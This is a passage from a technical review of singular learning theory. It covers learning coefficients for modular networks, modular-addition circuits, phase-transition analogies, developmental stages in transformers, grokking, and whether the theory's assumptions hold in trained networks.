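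Even if modular solutions did have lower coefficients, that alone would not show that training finds them. Calling solutions with low λ "favoured" relies on what Wang and Murfet, following Watanabe, call internal model selection, in which the Bayesian posterior puts more weight on solutions with lower coefficients when their losses are equal. Cullen and colleagues separate this statistical effect from the question of when gradient descent moves between solutions. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on the field's problems, including the question of which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data.

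### Modules in sequence

The additivity theorem does not cover modules that pass results from one to the next, as the stages of many computations do. The network y = abx is the smallest example, with one weight in each stage. When the true slope is 1, each weight has λ = 1/2 if the other is fixed at a solution. Together they still have λ = 1/2 rather than 1, because the second stage can undo a change in the first.

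Longer chains of linear stages show the same effect. Suppose each stage is a 3×3 matrix and the true map has rank 3. One stage has λ = 9/2. Two stages have 18 weights between them, but the second stage can undo any invertible change to the three intermediate variables. Nine directions in weight space therefore leave the overall map unchanged, and λ stays at 9/2. Adding more stages of the same size does not change λ.

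Bushnaq and colleagues try to recover additivity for connected modules by making the loss of the earlier module stricter. Their constrained loss is the earlier module's own loss plus the mean squared change in each of the variables v₁, …, v_m that it passes to the later module. Any direction that keeps the constrained loss at zero leaves all these variables unchanged, so it cannot interact with free directions in the later module. They conclude that, with the connecting weights fixed, λ for the whole network equals λ for the constrained loss plus λ for the later module.

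The sum of the coefficients is only an upper bound. If the later module depends smoothly on the variables it receives, the total loss is at most a constant times the sum of the constrained loss and the later module's loss. By another result in Lin, if one function is at most a constant times another, its coefficient is no larger. But the total loss can be much smaller than the sum of the two losses, because the later module may compensate for changes in the v_i. For y = abx with true slope 1, the mediating variable is ax. The constrained loss is (a − 1)² and the later module's loss is (b − 1)², so the formula gives λ = 1 instead of the correct 1/2.

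The error is small when the connection between the stages is narrow. Suppose each stage has 1,000 weights, all well determined when the other stage is fixed, and ten ReLU units connect them. If rescaling these units is the only way for one stage to compensate for changes in the other, there are ten free directions and λ = 1,990/2 = 995, compared with a sum of 1,000. If the ten variables pass between the stages without a nonlinearity, there are a hundred free directions and λ = 950. Additivity can therefore hold approximately for modules in sequence, depending on how many variables pass between them and how freely the later stage can undo changes to those variables.

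### A measure of modularity

Connections in a real network vary in strength, so Bushnaq and colleagues also propose a way to weigh them. They measure the geometry at a chosen tolerance ε. If variable v_i reaches the other module through a weight w_i, a change in v_i affects the loss in proportion to w_i². A weight of about √ε or less therefore has no noticeable effect at that tolerance. For weights between √ε and 1, they estimate that the connection removes

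γ_i = γ (1 − 2 log w_i / log ε)

degrees of freedom, where γ is the number removed by a connection of strength 1.

This formula comes from measuring each constraint at its own tolerance. To keep w_i² times the squared change in v_i below ε, the squared change need only be below ε/w_i². A weak connection therefore constrains v_i less precisely than a strong one, and the number of degrees of freedom it removes decreases along with the logarithm of the required precision.

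Apart from a common factor, each connection contributes log(w_i/√ε). Bushnaq and colleagues suggest dividing the network into modules to minimize the sum of these logarithms over connections between modules. With ε = 10⁻⁶, connections weaker than 0.001 contribute nothing. Two connections of strength 0.01 contribute as much as one of strength 0.1, even though the single connection's squared strength is fifty times the sum of theirs.

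The comparison depends on ε. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of w_i/√ε, added over the connections.

| Tolerance ε | Two connections of 0.01 | One connection of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 3 |

The network with two weak connections is more modular than the other at a coarse tolerance but less modular at a fine one. The measure also depends on the scaling of the variables. Doubling v_i and halving w_i leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers the score by log 2, so the variables need a common normalisation first.

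The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same number of degrees of freedom at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the constraints are probably rarely fully independent in practice, and present the formula as a rough starting guess. They meant it to be used after a change of basis that removes some of the network's redundancy. In a follow-up, a version of that basis gave sparse, modular and interpretable representations of toy models but was much less useful for large language models.

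### Degeneracy on part of the data

Measuring the learning coefficient λ separately on different kinds of input can help show which weights belong together, which a single coefficient for the whole dataset cannot do. This is because the weights of a module that an input does not use can vary without changing the loss on that input. Suppose one module handles inputs of type A and another handles type B. Then λ measured on A includes only the first module's contribution, λ measured on B includes only the second's, and λ measured on both types together is the sum of the two.

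If the same weight handles both types, the total is lower than the sum. A model that stores one value for all ten labels has λ = 1/2 on each label and also on all ten together. A model with a separate entry for each label has λ = 1/2 on each but λ = 5 on all ten. Comparing the total with the sum distinguishes shared weights from separate ones, which the total alone does not do.

Learning coefficients can add even when two outputs share a weight. Suppose a model outputs x on one input and x + y on another, and both correct outputs are zero. Each input alone gives λ = 1/2 and the two together give λ = 1, although both outputs use the weight x. The change of coordinates u = x, v = x + y turns the model into two separate modules, and the learning coefficient is the same in both coordinate systems.

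Recent methods for decomposing networks look for directions instead of comparing learning coefficients. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which it describes as finding vectors in parameter space that can be removed on some inputs without affecting the output. The method trains these vectors so that each is simple and each input needs as few of them as possible. It also finds the relevant subsets of the data, whereas earlier work on learning coefficients for part of the data started from a subset chosen in advance.

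*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) starts from the similar hypothesis that a model with many free directions on all its training data probably has additional ones on any subset. It also assumes that local measurements approximate larger changes in the network well. Both approaches still treat independent parts of a network as detectable from the loss, but they use the directions themselves, which λ does not capture.

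### Parallel circuits in modular addition

Networks that add numbers modulo a prime p are a natural test of additivity, because they often learn several similar circuits. Each circuit uses one frequency k and gives a candidate answer c the clock score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The network sums these scores over its frequencies, according to the summary of earlier work in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes neurons that each learn a single frequency.

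Over all pairs of inputs and all candidate answers, cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated. If weight changes in one circuit only affected terms of its own frequency, the errors of different circuits would also be uncorrelated. The squared-error version of the behavioural loss would then split exactly into one term per circuit, and its learning coefficient would grow in proportion to the number of circuits. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related separation in training, where the leading interactions between gradients approximately decouple the frequencies. The circuits do not separate completely, however, because a general change to the weights can introduce new frequencies, and omitting some pairs from the training set can make different frequencies correlated.

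The training loss may not require every circuit, because a few might be enough if the network only has to give the right answer. The table shows the possibilities for three circuits with one weight each. In each row, λ is the learning coefficient at the point where all three circuits are correct.

| Circuits that must be correct | Excess loss | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | x² + y² + z² | 3/2 | 1 |
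| Any two | x²y² + y²z² + x²z² | 3/4 | 1 |
| Any one | x²y²z² | 1/2 | 3 |

The sum rule gives the top row, and the product rule gives the bottom row. The middle row follows from the Newton polyhedron, which the diagonal enters at (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). λ grows in proportion to the number of circuits only if the network needs all of them.

In 2023, researchers used sampling to estimate λ for trained one-layer networks. The estimates grew in proportion to p for networks that had learned addition modulo p, and roughly as p² for networks that had memorised a random operation. For p = 53, different training runs produced between four and seven circuits, but the estimates were all within about 10% of each other. If the circuits' coefficients had added up, the value for seven circuits would have been 75% higher than for four.

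The estimates were also about twice the theoretical value for one circuit. The researchers suggested that a good solution might need at least two circuits, with the rest redundant. In the idealised model where any two of c similar circuits are enough, λ at a point with all c intact is c/(c − 1) times the value for one circuit. This ratio falls from 1.33 for four circuits to 1.17 for seven, which fits the weak dependence on circuit count but not the factor of two. The researchers also noted that a network with several circuits has a noticeably lower loss than it would if the extra circuits were redundant. They expected λ to be independent of the number of circuits only at intermediate strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, and to grow with that number when strong regularisation keeps the circuits small.

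Other evidence suggests that networks do need several circuits together. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined was far less accurate with one circle than with three. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the network combines partial information from several cycles, which would also make them complementary rather than redundant. This may depend on the tolerance, since a network can need more circuits to give the right answer with high confidence than to give it at all.

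The number of circuits does affect other measures of structure. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that in networks with six to eight significant frequencies, the rank of certain weight matrices was always exactly twice the number of frequencies, because each frequency needs one dimension for its cosine and one for its sine. The rank therefore gives the number of circuits in those networks, whereas the 2023 estimates of λ barely differ between networks with four circuits and networks with seven.

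Network width is another possible influence on λ. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for networks with squaring units in which each hidden unit adds the same amount to λ at generic solutions, until λ reaches its maximum. Because the formula depends on the number of units rather than the number of frequencies, two networks of equal width could have the same λ but different numbers of circuits. Duplicate units count only once, and special algebraic relations between units can lower λ further. The formula does not fully explain the 2023 results either, because those estimates grew more slowly than network size, and the networks and loss functions may differ in ways that matter.

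No later study appears to have varied the number of circuits while holding the width and the loss fixed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* points to a way to do this. It compares a reference network with an "equalized" one that depends on more frequencies, and measures accuracy after keeping or removing chosen frequencies. Estimating λ for such a pair at several tolerances would show whether the extra circuits add to the coefficient, and the removal tests would show whether the network needs them.

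## The physics analogy: phases and order parameters

Researchers often say that a network goes through a phase transition when it switches from one solution to another. In physics, a phase is a state of matter with its own properties, such as ice or liquid water. A phase transition is a change from one phase to another as a control variable, such as temperature, varies. If each algorithm had its own phase, with its own minimum of the loss, one algorithm would replace another at each transition.

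### Landau's free energy

Iron is magnetic below about 770 °C and loses its magnetism above that temperature. In 1937 the physicist Lev Landau described such transitions with a single number s, the order parameter, which is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For iron, s is the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' magnetic moments line up. Near the transition, Landau took the free energy of a state with magnetisation s to be

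F(s) = a·s² + b·s⁴,

where b is positive and a changes sign at the critical temperature. The material settles at the value of s that minimises F. Above the critical temperature a is positive, and the only minimum is s = 0. Below it a is negative, s = 0 becomes a maximum, and there are two minima at s = ±√(−a/2b). These are mirror images, and the iron ends up in one of them.

The lowest value of F is 0 when a is positive and −a²/(4b) when a is negative. The two expressions and their slopes match at a = 0, but the second derivative jumps from −1/(2b) to 0. Physicists call this a continuous transition because s grows gradually from zero. Melting, by contrast, is a first-order transition, in which ice and water correspond to separate minima and the state jumps from one to the other when the second becomes lower.

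The model y = w²x has exactly Landau's form. If the true slope is θ, which may now be negative, the squared error in the slope is

(w² − θ)² = w⁴ − 2θw² + θ².

This is Landau's expression with s = w, a = −2θ and b = 1, plus a constant. The best weight is 0 when θ is negative and ±√θ when it is positive. The learned weight is therefore an order parameter, and the true slope is the control variable. The learning coefficient λ is 1/4 at the transition and 1/2 on either side of it.

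### Regions of parameter space as phases

Singular learning theorists more often use the number of examples n as the control variable. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) cover parameter space with regions, each with its own best parameter, and call them phases "rather loosely". The free energy formula gives each region a free energy of about nL + λ log n + c, where c contains the terms that change slowly with n or not at all. A simple region with a high loss can therefore have a lower free energy than a complex region with a lower loss when n is small, but a higher one when n is large.

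Let ΔL be the amount by which the complex region's loss is lower and Δλ the amount by which its coefficient is higher. If we ignore the constants, the two free energies are equal when

nΔL = Δλ log n.

With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the two regions have equal posterior probability when n/log n = 500, or at about n = 4,170, where nΔL and Δλ log n are both 41.7. At n = 4,000, nΔL is 40 and Δλ log n is 41.5, so the simple region still has the higher posterior probability. Above about n = 4,170, the complex region has the higher probability.

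The odds shift over several hundred examples, from about nine to one in favour of the simple region at 3,920 examples to about nine to one against it at 4,420. The constants can also move the crossover, for instance to about 4,510 examples if c is larger by 3 in the complex region. Sampling noise can move it too. If the difference in loss on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total random difference is typically about 6.5 at this sample size, which moves the crossover by roughly 700 examples in either direction.

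Part of the analogy with temperature is exact to leading order. Dividing the free energy by n gives L + (λ log n)/n, which has the form of energy minus temperature times entropy. The temperature is 1/n, and the entropy is −λ log n, the logarithm of the volume of parameters with excess loss below 1/n. Collecting more data is therefore like cooling. Water freezes when cooled because ice has lower energy, and liquid water's higher entropy counts for less at low temperatures. The average excess loss under the posterior is about λ/n, so λ corresponds to the heat capacity, the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. Lau and colleagues' sampling estimator relies on this relation.

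### Non-smooth free energies and degenerate minima

The word "singularity" has two meanings here. In the physics of phase transitions, it usually means a point where the free energy is not a smooth function of the control variable. In singular learning theory, it means a degenerate point of the loss as a function of the weights. Both occur at a = 0 in Landau's expression, where the second derivative of the lowest free energy with respect to a jumps, and the remaining term, b·s⁴, has a degenerate minimum at s = 0. Both also occur at θ = 0 in the model y = w²x.

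A degenerate minimum and a phase transition can each occur without the other. If we keep the true slope of y = w²x at zero and add examples, the minimum is degenerate at every sample size, but the free energy is (1/4) log n plus a constant, and no transition occurs.

Conversely, suppose a model with one weight has two ordinary quadratic minima, and one has 0.01 lower loss but 100 times the curvature. Both have λ = 1/2. The extra curvature adds ½ log 100, or about 2.3, to the free energy of the sharper minimum, so the posterior shifts from the flatter minimum to the sharper one at about 230 examples. Both minima are nondegenerate, so their germs are equivalent by the Morse lemma. A sudden change in the posterior is therefore not evidence that the two solutions have different geometry.

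When the coefficients differ, they help determine the sample size at which the transition happens. But the germ of the population loss at each solution is the same before and after the transition, and only the posterior probability of each region changes.

### System size, equilibrium and universality

The free energy of a finite collection of atoms depends smoothly on temperature, so strictly sharp transitions exist only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of atoms goes to infinity. In learning, n acts as the inverse temperature, so increasing it lowers the temperature rather than simply enlarging the system. The number of modules that switch together is closer to system size, because their losses and coefficients add. If 100 identical modules switched at once, ΔL and Δλ would both be 100 times larger. The crossover would stay at n = 4,170, but the odds would reverse over about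 5 examples instead of 500.

In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) translate the same terms differently. They match the thermodynamic limit with over-parameterisation, and temperature with the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. A "phase transition" in their sense may therefore be unrelated to a crossover in sample size. They also note that the loss is not strictly a physical energy function, since it depends on the data and can change with the training procedure.

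A more serious difference is that training may not reach equilibrium. A physical system in equilibrium visits each state with a probability determined by its energy, and the Bayesian posterior has the same form by definition. Huang and Deng point out that the noise in gradient descent varies with direction, weights and data, so training need not settle into a distribution of this form. Murfet acknowledged in the interview with Filan that the step from the posterior to training had no rigorous justification, and that it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions were relevant to very large models.

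Near a continuous transition, physical systems with very different components can share the same critical exponents, which is called universality. A fluid at its critical point, for example, has the same exponents as certain magnets. The learning coefficient is also an exponent, but it varies with the architecture and the data, and there is no comparable theorem that groups trained networks into classes that share it. Physicists value universality because the exponents do not depend on microscopic details. A mechanism consists of such details, so universality would make it harder to infer a network's algorithm from its exponent.

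### An order parameter for a learned algorithm

Any function s(w) of the weights gives a free energy in Landau's sense. At each value of s, this free energy is minus the logarithm of the total posterior probability of the weights with that value. If it has two separate minima, s distinguishes two phases, but it is difficult to choose an s that distinguishes algorithms.

Such a quantity should stay the same when someone reorders the hidden units or rescales the weights without changing the computation. It should differ between two algorithms even when their outputs agree. We should also be able to specify it before seeing which solutions the network finds, because otherwise we can always invent a quantity that separates them.

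The gated model, which contains both a shared value and a lookup table, has a natural candidate for an order parameter: the fraction of the output that comes from the table. This fraction is 0 for the shared solution and 1 for the lookup solution, although both give the same answers. But it is an obvious choice only because we built the model and know its two mechanisms. In a trained network, the response-symmetry measure of Zhong and colleagues comes closest to an order parameter, because it changed sharply as they varied the strength of attention. They too knew the mechanisms, the clock and pizza algorithms, when they designed it.

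The learning coefficient is a poor order parameter because it equals 1/2 on both sides of the transition in y = w²x. One would expect the same of a heat capacity. Physicists often detect a transition from a peak in the heat capacity, or in a susceptibility, which measures how strongly a quantity responds to a small change in conditions, but they have to measure something else to identify the new phase.

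### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

The toy model that Chen and colleagues studied comes from work at the AI company Anthropic on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The model compresses six inputs into two numbers and tries to reconstruct the inputs from them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Only one input is nonzero at a time. The matrix W has six columns with two entries each, so each column is a point in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the pentagon solution, five columns form a regular pentagon and the sixth is zero, so the model does not represent the sixth input. In the hexagon solution, the model represents all six inputs.

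| Solution | Population loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth input | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Here each coefficient λ is half the number of directions in parameter space that change the loss. The model has 18 parameters, and rotating the whole figure never changes the loss. At the hexagon, the other 17 directions all change it, so λ = 17/2. At the pentagon, the sixth column and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 14/2.

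From the pentagon to the hexagon, ΔL = 0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5. On these values alone, the crossover would come at about 445 examples. The standard Gaussian prior assigns higher density to small weights, so the hexagon's larger weights add 2.75 to its free energy. Including this constant, Chen and colleagues predicted a crossover at 601 examples.

They tested the prediction by sampling the posterior with a Markov chain method, using ten datasets of each size. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the smallest convex shape containing all six points and by the number of positive biases. The corner count works as an order parameter, though they chose it after working out the solutions. The main transition from pentagon to hexagon occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples the classification became unreliable, so they drew no conclusions from the apparent agreement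 there.

This quantitative prediction succeeded, and it uses exact values of λ instead of estimates. But the pentagon and the hexagon compute different functions, so the experiment supports the theory of how the posterior moves between solutions but does not test whether λ can distinguish mechanisms with the same outputs.

Training gave different results. Chen and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting close to a four-sided solution so that the network would pass through high-loss critical points early on. Fewer than 10 of 30 random seeds produced a transition. In those runs, the loss stayed level while the network was near one known critical point, then dropped as the network moved to another, and the estimated λ rose. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples at n = 100, also spent most of their time near known critical points.

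The transition from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in training. At 1,000 examples, the approximation that correctly located the Bayesian transition favours the hexagon over the pentagon by more than 1,000 to 1. Gradient descent evidently does not move to a region just because the posterior favours it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier.

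They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves between two phases, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Of the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, six appeared to have such a counterpart and two were inconclusive, which is modest support. If the loss falls and λ rises, the crossover equation always has a solution when the constants are ignored, so the hypothesis adds little to the observation that λ rose. It also doesn't predict when a transition will happen during training.

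### Developmental stages in transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (a revised version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar transitions in two larger networks. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input.

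They estimated λ throughout training and smoothed the resulting curve. They then marked a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat against the logarithm of training time. This gave five stages for each network. Separately, they measured the networks' behaviour and internal structure. For the language model they found:

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
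| 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and begins to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| 5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stages do not mark when each structure first appears. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. Training with different random seeds gave similar divisions into stages. In the regression network, the estimates of λ showed clear boundaries between stages that statistics of the Hessian did not.

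These results are good evidence that the estimated λ responds to changes in internal structure, at least in networks of this size, but weaker evidence for phases in the Bayesian sense. Hoogland and colleagues borrow the idea of stages from the posterior by analogy. They call for future work to establish a causal connection between degeneracy and structure, and they expect only large-scale changes to appear as separate stages.

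The decreases in λ are also hard to fit into the crossover picture. In the language model, the estimate of λ fell during stage 3. In the regression network, it fell during stages 3 and 4, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the equation nΔL = Δλ log n has no solution for n > 1, so the later solution is favoured at every sample size unless the constants reverse the order. If these stages were moves between phases, they could be exceptions to the antecedent hypothesis.

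Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of network development do not account for these falls in λ. In the regression network, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero during the same stages, so the outputs no longer depended on many other parameters. The researchers conjecture that this partly explains the fall. The network also became worse at handling unusually large inputs, so its performance did not improve on all inputs as λ fell.

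### Grokking

In grokking, a network reaches almost perfect training accuracy, performs badly on held-out data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. The amount of data stays fixed during training, and Cullen and colleagues explicitly decline to treat training time as sample size, so we can't assume that the improvement is a phase transition from a memorising algorithm to a general one.

They trained networks with 1,024 squaring units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on held-out data increased, although the estimates used only training data. An estimate of the trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of total curvature, followed λ through the transition. Afterwards λ kept falling while the trace began to rise, so λ contains some information that the trace does not.

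Their formulas do not establish that the general solution has the lower coefficient. For these settings, the formula for the memorising solution gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the formula for a generic solution reached by feature learning gives about 80,900, which is the opposite of the order their account requires. The two values are not really comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and so leaves out their contribution. Duplicate units would lower the second value, but it would fall below even the top of the memorising range only if at most 343 of the network's 1,024 units were distinct.

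Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, where a reaction's rate depends exponentially on an energy divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada proposed that the time from memorising to generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. A line fitted to the logarithm of the delay against the free energy change had a negative slope but explained little of the variation.

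Lakkapragada counts this as consistent with the hypothesis, but the printed formula gives a positive slope if the effective temperature is positive. A deeper problem is that the Arrhenius law uses the height of the energy barrier between two states, not the difference between their energies. A ball in a high valley can stay there for a long time if the ridge beside it is high enough, even if the next valley is much lower. Lakkapragada leaves estimating these barriers to future work. In a second experiment with 60 superposition models, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

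### The precedent of catastrophe theory

The attempt to read form from the singularities of a potential has a history. In *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972), the mathematician René Thom studied how the minima of a smooth function appear, merge and vanish as control variables change. With at most four control variables, the typical local possibilities reduce to seven forms, which he called elementary catastrophes. The best known is the cusp,

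V(s) = s⁴ + as² + hs,

which is Landau's expression with b = 1 and an extra linear term. It has two minima when 8a³ + 27h² is negative and one when it is positive. As a and h cross the boundary between these regions, one minimum can disappear and the system jumps to the other. The degenerate function s⁴, at a = h = 0, determines the whole pattern around it. Thom hoped to explain the development of living forms in this way, and Christopher Zeeman applied the theory to aggression in dogs, stock-market crashes and prison riots.

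Hoogland and colleagues cite Thom as part of their motivation, along with the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling through branching valleys. They note that the theory of such jumps concentrates on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages, whereas they study how degeneracy changes during a stage.

Catastrophe theory has two conventions for when a system with two minima jumps from one to the other. Under the Maxwell convention, the system jumps as soon as the other minimum becomes lower, while under the delay convention it stays until its own minimum disappears. The Bayesian posterior follows something like the Maxwell convention, with free energy as the potential. Gradient descent is closer to the delay convention, as the missing transition from pentagon to hexagon illustrates, but the comparison is loose because the loss on a fixed dataset does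 not change during training, so no minimum disappears. A network leaves a plateau either because the plateau is a saddle, from which the loss can still decrease, or because noise carries the network over a barrier.

In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Héctor Sussmann severely criticized these applications in *Nature*. (Sussmann later proved the 1992 theorem about redundant hidden units.) They objected that the applications relied on loose qualitative arguments, attached numbers to poorly defined quantities, and assumed mathematical conditions that nobody had shown to hold.

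The objection about mathematical conditions is weaker against singular learning theory. Nobody had shown that an angry dog or a prison minimises a potential, whereas a network's loss is an explicit function that training is designed to reduce. Thom's classification would still not apply to most networks, because it excludes minima with free directions. For example, x² is zero along a whole line in the plane, and adding a small function of y can create any pattern of hills and valleys along that line. No finite number of control variables covers all these possibilities. Watanabe's volume law avoids the problem because resolution of singularities works for every analytic function, but it gives an exponent instead of a short list of forms. The remaining unproved assumption is that gradient descent behaves like the posterior.

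The complaint about numbers applies to much of the experimental work. Cullen and colleagues found that estimates of λ for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, and Lakkapragada's slope changed sign depending on how a transition was defined. The polygon experiment is an exception, because the losses and coefficients of the pentagon and hexagon are known exactly.

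The charge of qualitative looseness applies most clearly to developmental stages. Almost any sudden change resembles a cusp if the coordinates can be stretched freely, and a training run has many internal changes that might be matched with a bend in a curve. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either network, but this did not count against the theory because they never claimed to have measured everything. The prediction of 601 examples, by contrast, could have failed. Researchers could test claims about stages in a similar way by predicting which structure should form in which stage, then checking those predictions on new architectures.

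## Whether the theory's conditions hold in trained networks

The theorems about the learning coefficient λ concern a Bayesian learner with unlimited data, at a minimum of the population loss. To apply them to a trained network, researchers must assume that its weights lie at or near a minimum, that gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior, that exact degeneracy matters with finite data, and that their estimates of λ are reliable. None of these assumptions holds exactly.

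### Weights that are not at a minimum

The definition of λ requires a point where no nearby parameter has a lower loss. Training usually stops before the weights reach such a point, and checking for one in a space of millions of dimensions is impractical. Bushnaq and colleagues note that removing parts of a transformer trained on modular addition can lower its loss, perhaps because training had not fully converged.

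This affects the sampling method of Lau and colleagues directly. The method draws weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here β is an inverse temperature that sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ sets how closely it stays to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

If w* is a minimum and γ is small, the samples' loss exceeds L_n(w*) by about λ/(nβ) on average, so the estimate is close to λ. If the loss at w* is Δ higher than at the nearby minimum, the estimate is about λ − nβΔ. Suppose the loss is w²/2 and nβ = 100. Then λ = 1/2, but the estimate would be 0 if training stopped at w = 0.1 and −1.5 if it stopped at w = 0.2.

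A larger γ reduces this error by keeping the samples close to w*, but it also reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss rises slowly. The behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the trained network, avoids the error because the trained weights always minimise it. A third reply is to rely on the order of the estimates, not their values. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) do this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, where they acknowledge that they mostly estimate λ at points that are unlikely to be minima. But Δ can differ between two networks, or between two moments in training, so the order may also be wrong. For example, the estimate could fall because the weights have moved further from a minimum, while the geometry stayed the same.

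### Gradient descent and the posterior

The posterior compares all regions of parameter space, while gradient descent follows a single path. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, training never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior strongly favoured the hexagon. A theoretical analysis from August 2026, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a partial reply. It studies a simplified model of noisy gradient descent,

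dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss, B is random motion of equal strength in every direction, and 1/β is the learning rate. When β is large, a process that starts on the zero set of V stays close to it, and the noise moves it along the set.

Suppose V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), whose zero set is the two coordinate axes, and the process starts on the x₁-axis. It can move away from the axis only until βV is of order one, so x₂ can be as large as about β^(−1/(2k₂)) |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂). The low-loss channel around the axis therefore widens towards the origin. Because its motion is random, the process spends more time where the channel is wider, which produces an average pull towards the origin of strength (k₁/k₂)/|x₁|.

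If k₁ is larger than k₂, the process reaches the origin, switches to the x₂-axis and stays there. For V = x₁⁴x₂², it moves from points with λ = 1/2 to points with λ = 1/4. If k₁ = k₂ = 1, V has the same form as the loss of the two-weight network with true slope 0. The process then moves along one axis until both weights are zero, and stops. The origin has the same λ as the rest of the axes and differs only in its multiplicity. Without noise, gradient flow from a random start almost never reaches the origin.

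More generally, the analysis divides the zero set into pieces on which λ and the multiplicity m are constant, and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each piece. The process would move to pieces with a lower λ, or with the same λ and a higher m, and would not return. This supports the assumption about gradient descent, because the bias toward degenerate solutions comes from noisy descent rather than from Bayes' rule.

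There are still gaps between the result and real training. The paper does not prove that the process converges to the candidate motion. It requires that V be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks, and that the noise be equal in all directions. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from random batches, and it disappears when a network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. The motion is also slow, since one unit of time in the equation corresponds to β² training steps, or a million at a learning rate of 0.001.

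In addition, V is the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's λ is defined by the population loss. In the earlier model that mixes squaring with the absolute value, training only on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 lets the noise move w freely, even if the population also includes the input 2, which determines w. Finally, the process can reach only solutions connected to its starting point by a continuous path through the zero set, while the posterior has no such restriction.

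### Degeneracy with finite data

λ describes volumes in the limit where the tolerance ε goes to zero, which corresponds to infinitely many examples. A network trained on finite data has probably learned a procedure plus some noise, and the noise can remove an exact degeneracy. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues measure λ(ε) at a chosen tolerance. Their example, K = c²w² + w⁴, has an exact solution. Solving K = ε for w gives half the length of the interval where K < ε, and differentiating the logarithm of that length gives

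λ(ε) = 1/4 + 1/(4√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)).

The table shows the values for c = 0.1. The middle column uses the rule that n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n.

| Tolerance ε | Examples | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 0.262 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.362 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 0.495 |

The formula confirms that the crossover from 1/4 to 1/2 is at ε of order c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues print the threshold as c^(1/4), which appears to be an error and would put the crossover near 0.18 for c = 0.001. (Their volume for small ε also has c² where it should have c, which does not affect the exponent.)

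The correct threshold strengthens their argument. A direction with c = 0.001 behaves as if exactly degenerate until the number of examples reaches about a trillion, so approximate degeneracy is enough at any realistic sample size. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count of a network as twice the coefficient of its behavioural loss at tolerance ε. They conjecture that this is the number of parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour to that accuracy after all redundancy is removed.

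However, the germ of the loss does not determine λ(ε), which depends on the loss throughout a region of finite size and can differ after a nonlinear change of coordinates. A theorem that links a program to the germ of its loss therefore does not automatically apply to λ(ε).

### The reliability of the estimates

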